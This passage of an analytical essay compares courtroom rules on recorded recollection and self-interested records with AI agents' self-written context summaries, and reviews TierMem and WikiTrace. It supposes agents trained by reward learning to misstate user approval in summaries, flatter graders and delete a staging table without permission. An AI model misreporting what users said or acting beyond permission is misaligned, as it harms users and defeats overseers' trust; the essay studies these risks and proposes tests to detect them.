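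Training could widen this gap. A developer can train a model to write its own summaries by letting it work, summarise and continue, then rewarding it when the whole task succeeds. Fu and colleagues mention DeltaMem, which uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach a single agent to manage its memory of people from start to finish. Such training favours summaries that keep what the model will need later, which is what supporters of self-written summaries want.

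But the reward depends on how the developer defines success. Suppose that the training task is to tidy a database, and the score doesn't fall when the agent deletes a table without permission. If the agent's summary records a vague message as an approval, the agent won't stop to ask, so it may earn a higher reward than it would with an accurate summary. The model would then learn to write summaries that misstate what the user said but help it finish the task. To prevent this, the developer would have to score the summaries against the transcript as well as scoring the task.

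A model trained this way may also develop shorthand that it reads well and other models don't. If an engineer then gave it another model's summary and its performance fell, she might conclude that the summary was less accurate when it was only unfamiliar. To compare their accuracy, she would have to check the facts in both summaries.

### A controlled comparison

Testing the claim about working agents requires an experiment in which only the writer of the summary changes. An engineer could run it as follows:

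1. Let an agent work until its context is nearly full, then make identical copies of the transcript. Before anyone summarises it, list the user's permissions, restrictions and other facts that a good summary should contain.
2. Have the working agent summarise one copy as the next step in its work. Give another copy to the same model in a fresh call, and a third to a different model. All three get the same instructions and the same limit on length.
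3. Give a further copy to the different model without the working agent's reasoning.
4. Have people who don't know who wrote each summary compare it with the transcript, counting false statements and omissions separately.
5. Continue the task several times from each summary, using both models as the continuing agent. Record whether the task succeeds and whether the agent breaks any of the user's restrictions.

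The first two summaries come from the same model, so comparing them would show whether being in the middle of the work helps. Comparing the fresh call with the different model would show the effect of changing models. The summary written without the reasoning would show how much of the worker's advantage comes from information that software could pass to another summarizer. If a model continues more successfully from its own summaries even though they contain as many errors as the others, its summaries are more useful to it but no more accurate.

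The engineer would need many transcripts, because misstated approvals may be rare, and a large gap between two small error counts can arise by chance. If two equally accurate writers each summarized 200 approvals and made 11 errors between them, the errors would split nine to two, or more unevenly, about 6% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 3%, at the usual 5% significance level, she would need roughly 1,500 independent approvals for each writer. Giving both writers the same transcripts could reduce that number, but taking several approvals from one transcript would raise it, because those approvals are not independent.

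## Motive, and whether the record can be tested later

A usually accurate writer may be less accurate when she stands to gain from a particular answer. Suppose the cyclist's lawyer visits the woman the morning after the collision and helps her write a statement for the trial. The collision is still fresh in her memory, and she can vouch for every line. But the lawyer chose the questions and may have supplied some of the words, for example by replacing "drove off" with "fled".

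### The impaired-memory requirement

A court can admit a witness's record under the recorded recollection exception only if she has lost some of her memory of the events. The Advisory Committee described this requirement as the principal controversy over the exception. The requirement does not make a record more accurate, but the committee adopted it out of concern about records made for lawsuits. It predicted in its notes to the rules that dropping the requirement would encourage "statements carefully prepared for purposes of litigation" under the supervision of lawyers, investigators or insurance adjusters.

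In 1975, Westman counted 28 states and most federal courts that had the requirement, and seven states, the District of Columbia and one federal appeals court that did not. He sided with the smaller group. He quoted a Maryland court's remark from 1887 that few people can recall the details of past transactions perfectly, and a Colorado court's remark that a written record "is constant for all time". If the record is better than the memory, the requirement keeps the better evidence from the jury whenever the witness still remembers the events.

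Defenders of the requirement feared that witnesses would write everything down with a lawyer's help and then "retreat behind the writing" when the other side questioned them. If the woman were asked how she could read a license plate in poor light, for example, she would reply that it was all in her statement.

Westman thought this fear exaggerated. He wanted judges to admit a trustworthy record if there was a need for it, however much the witness still remembered. His examples were police officers, bookkeepers and court reporters, whose records of routine work are more accurate than their memories of it. But a careful record made at the time is nearly always more accurate than memory, so his test of need would exclude very little.

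The Committee's requirement has a different weakness, because it does little about how a statement was written. A statement drafted by a lawyer passes once the witness forgets the event, even though the lawyer's influence remains. The requirement also gives a friendly witness with a well-drafted statement a reason to say she has forgotten. Hale accepted that witnesses may pretend to forget whenever lawyers use recorded recollection, but he thought questioning them about it was a sufficient safeguard.

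For an agent, the requirement would exclude almost nothing, because every summary that replaces a transcript meets it, whatever the writer's purpose. An engineer worried about that purpose has to ask about it directly.

### A report made for a lawsuit

The leading case on a record's purpose is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), which arose from an accident at a railway crossing in Massachusetts on Christmas night, 1940. Two days later, an assistant superintendent of the railway and a representative of the state's utilities commission took a statement from the train's driver, who died before the trial. The railway's trustees offered the statement under the 1936 statute on business records, claiming the driver had signed it in the regular course of business.

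The Court upheld the decision to exclude the driver's report, which, in the Committee's summary, was for use "in litigating, not railroading". Most of the courts that Hale surveyed would have accepted a two-day delay, so the report's exclusion had nothing to do with freshness.

The appeals court had gone further, calling the statement "dripping with motivations to misrepresent". The Committee found this disturbing. Routine gives a business a reason to keep accurate records, and that reason is missing when a record is made outside the routine. But courts had not traditionally excluded business records for being self-serving. Judge Clark, who dissented in the appeals court, pointed out that a court could exclude almost any grocer's account book on this basis, since the grocer gains if the book shows that a customer owes him money.

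Other courts considered who had wanted the record. One excluded a doctor's report on an injured person when the party that had requested it offered it as evidence. Another admitted such a report when the opposing party offered it. Some courts accepted accident reports required by statute, because the writers were not preparing for the lawsuit that followed. The Committee doubted that any formula could cover all these cases, so it left judges to decide which regularly kept records were untrustworthy.

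In these decisions, the courts considered what the writer expected the record to be used for and whether it favoured the person who wanted it. Those questions are closer to the Committee's original worry than the impairment requirement is.

### Questioning a witness who has forgotten

A witness who has forgotten an event may still be able to answer questions about her motives. The woman, for example, can say whether she knew the driver and whether a lawyer helped with her statement. *United States of America v. Clifford E. Payne* (US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, 1974) shows how far such questions can go.

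A jury had convicted three brothers of conspiring to pass counterfeit $10 notes. A fourth brother, Burrell Payne, had pleaded guilty, and the prosecution called him as a witness. He recognised his brothers but claimed not to remember the events or the interview in which a Secret Service officer had written down his answers. Burrell had broken off that interview without signing the statement, complaining of dizziness and loss of memory, but the trial judge admitted it.

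Winter, writing for the majority, upheld the convictions. He reasoned that the brothers' lawyers could have asked Burrell about other events of the period and about any bias against his brothers. Prosecutors could have asked why he had forgotten and whether his brothers had put pressure on him. The jury could also watch him and decide whether he had really forgotten. Widener dissented on this point, calling Burrell's presence "a nullity" with respect to the statement because the brothers were no better off than if Burrell had stayed away.

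Each judge was right about a different danger. Questions about bias help a jury decide whether Burrell was honest when he spoke to the officer, but not whether he was correct. He said in his statement that he believed other brothers had counterfeit notes too, and no lawyer could find out why.

The same gap weakens the Arizona court's argument that a forgetful witness has already admitted all that a lawyer could show about her memory. Her admission is about her memory at trial, but the value of her record depends on how well she remembered the event when she wrote it.

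The witness in *United States v. Owens* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court case that set the constitutional minimum for confronting a forgetful witness, remembered more than Burrell did. John Foster, a counsellor at a federal prison in California, was attacked and suffered severe memory loss, but he described the attack to an FBI investigator, identified James Owens as his attacker and picked out Owens's photograph. At the trial he clearly remembered making the identification, but not seeing his attacker. Defence counsel tried to revive his memory with hospital records, one of which indicated that he had blamed somebody else, but the records did not help him remember. The Court upheld the use of his identification.

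The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States* described the cross-examination as "highly productive". The questioning established that Foster could not remember seeing his attacker, but he could not explain why he might once have named another man. The most useful evidence against his identification was another document, and asking him about it did not settle which of his two accounts was right.

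Hale accepted cross-examination at an earlier trial in place of freshness, and it could fill part of this gap. He quoted a 1907 Vermont case on using a transcript of earlier testimony to refresh a witness's memory. The court thought the transcript would often be a safer reminder than a private note made soon after the event, partly because the witness had been on oath and lawyers had directed his attention to the facts that mattered. Hale's argument depends on the earlier lawyer having had a reason to press the same points. If the trial was about the cyclist's injuries, the lawyers may not have asked the woman about the plate.

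### Questioning an agent

Once compaction has removed the user's message, questioning the agent about the staging table is close to what Widener described, because the agent can only reread the summary. It can also report its standing instructions, which are still in its context and may show what it was trying to achieve. The engineer can read those instructions herself.

Questions asked before compaction would be more useful. A second model could ask which message approved the deletion, what the user was replying to, and whether anyone had asked to keep the table. If the software saved the answers with the summary, they would resemble Hale's cross-examined testimony. The second model would need instructions to look for errors, as an opposing lawyer would, and to ask about permissions, because checking whether the code works would not test the line about approval.

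If the software has kept the transcript, the engineer can also put it back into the model's context and question the model with the user's words in view, which no lawyer could do with Foster. The model's answer would be a new reading of the transcript, not a memory of why the summary used the word "approved", but a new reading is enough for deciding whether to delete the table.

### What a summary's writer may gain

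An engineer can say that a model has an interest in writing one kind of summary if its training or instructions make that kind more likely than another. This does not require supposing that the model wants anything.

Suppose an agent continues its work from a summary it wrote, and a grader also reads that summary as a progress report. If training has rewarded reports of completed steps and authorised actions, the agent may have learned to describe doubtful steps favourably. "The user approved deleting the staging table" would get a better grade than "the user said to clean up staging, and I have not asked what that means". Like the train driver, the agent has full knowledge of recent events and is writing partly for someone who will judge its conduct.

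The analogy to *Palmer* is not evidence of how graders affect language models. An engineer could measure the effect by having an agent summarize identical transcripts and telling it in half the runs that someone will grade the summary. More false approvals in those runs would show that the expected reader matters. But if the tendency came from training, the agent might write the same way whatever she told it, so she would also have to compare the model before and after that training.

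An outside summariser doesn't have the same reason to flatter the work, because it isn't being graded on it, but it may have other interests. If its developer rewards short summaries, it gains by leaving out the question that the user was answering. If it is rewarded for detecting misconduct, it may report that the user gave no permission even when the user clearly did. A summariser with no stake in the task has no reason to misrepresent it, but may also have little reason to be accurate, since another model will have to work from the summary.

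Judge Clark's point about the grocer applies here too. An engineer who rejected every summary that served its writer's interests would have very few left. She can instead consider whether each line helps or hurts the agent, as the courts did with the doctors' reports. If a graded summary contains the line "I dropped the table before asking", that line deserves more belief than one that excuses the deletion, because it counts against the agent.

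She can also separate the two uses by having the agent write working notes for itself and a different report for the grader. Someone would still need to check the notes against the transcript, but only for accuracy, because if the notes also affected the grade for progress, the agent would still have a reason to make them look good.

### Whether to consult the transcript first

Under the impairment requirement, a court turns to a witness's record only when she can't remember the event well enough to testify from memory. The closest thing an agent has to an intact memory is the surviving transcript, so the requirement would mean consulting the transcript wherever it survives and relying on the summary only where it doesn't.

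This order is easier to defend for agents than for people. Westman objected to putting memory first because the woman's note is probably more accurate than her memory a year later. But an agent's summary is a shortened copy of the transcript, so anything in it that the transcript doesn't support is likely to be an error.

Reading the whole transcript before every step would defeat the purpose of compaction, though. Rule 803(5) applies when a witness can't remember a matter well enough to testify "fully and accurately", even if they remember some of it. An agent could apply a similar test to its summary, and open the transcript when the summary isn't sufficient for the decision at hand.

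*From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TierMem, a memory system that works roughly this way. It stores a conversation as unchangeable pages of about 1,000 tokens and writes short summaries that link to those pages. For each question, a small router model checks whether the most relevant summaries are enough to answer it. If they aren't, the system reads the linked pages and then, if necessary, searches the rest of the conversation in at most three rounds.

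Zhu and colleagues compared this arrangement with answering every question from summaries and with consulting the original pages every time. The same model wrote the answers in all three versions, and another model judged them. The tests were again LoCoMo and LongMemEval. The token figures are averages per question and include the tokens the router reads.

| Version | LoCoMo accuracy | LoCoMo input tokens | LongMemEval accuracy | LongMemEval input tokens |
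|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | 260 | 67.8% | 380 |
| Router decides | 85.1% | 3,980 | 75.2% | 4,895 |
| Original pages every time | 87.3% | 7,398 | 80.8% | 7,298 |

On LoCoMo, the router recovered about four-fifths of the accuracy lost by relying on summaries, but on LongMemEval it recovered only a little over half. The paper's abstract reports a 54.1% reduction in input tokens on LoCoMo, but that figure excludes the router's own input. With that input included, the reduction is about 46%.

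The summaries failed mostly by leaving things out. Of their 378 wrong answers on LoCoMo, 41% came from missing information and 29% from replacing a specific detail with a general one, such as "Sweden" with "her home country". When the system went back to the original pages, the links helped it find what was missing, and it answered 81.7% of the questions correctly with links and 77.5% without them.

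The router was less dependable. It sent 39% of the LoCoMo questions to the original pages, but these included only 71.7% of the questions that needed those pages. Zhu and colleagues found that it often accepted a summary that shared keywords with the question but lacked the answer. They give two inconsistent counts of this mistake among the questions answered wrongly from summaries alone: 96 of 378 and 148 of 431.

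The line about the staging table could easily get past such a router. If the question is whether the user approved deleting the table, the line seems to answer it completely. A test of sufficiency can detect a vague summary but is much less likely to detect a precise one that is false.

TierMem can also add what it finds in the original pages to its summaries. Over three passes through the same LoCoMo questions, the number it answered correctly from summaries alone rose from 819 to 1,083, while overall accuracy stayed at about 85%. Repeating the questions made the improvement easier, because the system had already looked up many of the answers. But an agent also returns to the same facts during a long task, so it would benefit from looking up the user's exact words once and replacing its paraphrase with them.

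### Tracing a lesson to its source

While TierMem answers questions about conversations, *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that carry out tasks using lessons from earlier ones. The writer of a lesson is told only whether the earlier attempt succeeded or failed, so it has to guess which of many actions made the difference. According to one lesson, a household task was finished once an object was beside a lit lamp. The record of the original attempt contradicted this, and an agent that followed the lesson failed a task it could solve without any memory.

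WikiTrace extracts up to three lessons from each attempt. It links each lesson to a diagnosis of why the attempt succeeded or failed, and to the full record. A new agent receives all the lessons. Its instructions are to open the source if a lesson lacks a necessary detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed attempt, or if an action fails.

The most useful baseline, Insights Only, received the same lessons without the sources or the instructions to consult them. Lee and colleagues ran each version three times on eight sets of tasks. The table shows the average scores for the text-based simulations and for all eight sets. The "new" sets use rooms or target items that did not appear in the training tasks.

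| Tasks | No memory | Insights Only | WikiTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks in familiar rooms | 94.4 | 96.7 | 98.7 |
| ALFWorld, new rooms | 94.3 | 97.3 | 98.8 |
| ScienceWorld, science experiments | 83.7 | 94.9 | 96.1 |
| PlanCraft, crafting familiar Minecraft items | 72.3 | 88.7 | 93.3 |
| PlanCraft, new items | 56.3 | 73.0 | 81.3 |
| Average of all eight sets | 79.5 | 87.0 | 90.2 |

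Most of the improvement over no memory came from the lessons. Adding the sources and instructions raised the average by another 3.2 points and made each task cost 1.17 times as much. The largest gap, on new PlanCraft items, is among the least certain because scores there varied widely between trials. With a different model, WikiTrace led by 1.8 points on PlanCraft and ScienceWorld.

Lee and colleagues also found that, of the tasks the agent usually solved without memory, WikiTrace failed 4.5% and Insights Only failed 6.5%. The agent failed 9.7% when rerun without memory, so many such failures are ordinary variation. But another model reviewed failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three trials without memory, and attributed 26 of the Insights Only failures and 13 of the WikiTrace failures to wrong or misapplied lessons. This suggests that the sources helped the agent reject bad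 lessons.

The comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from reading the sources, because WikiTrace's agents also had instructions that encouraged them to doubt the lessons, and the baseline's agents did not. Even the runs in which WikiTrace's agents never opened a source scored 0.6 to 12.4 points higher than Insights Only in the text-based simulations, and the agents reported using fewer lessons. Testing a version with the same instructions but no sources would separate the two effects.

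The sources seem to have helped most after something went wrong. Agents that opened one after a blocked action, an unexpected obstacle or a doubt about a lesson outscored Insights Only by 10.4 points, compared with 3.7 points for agents that opened one when nothing had gone wrong. The agents chose when to look, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. Salle and colleagues saw no improvement when they gave agents a saved transcript and its location. WikiTrace's separate links and specific instructions may partly explain why its results differed from theirs, although the tasks and models also differed.

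In the staging table case, an agent would see few of these warnings. The line about approval is specific, it conflicts with nothing else in the summary, and the command to delete the table will probably run without an error. An agent told to look back only when it notices a problem would delete the table before checking the user's message. The engineer would have to require the agent to open that message before running the command, even when the summary seems complete.
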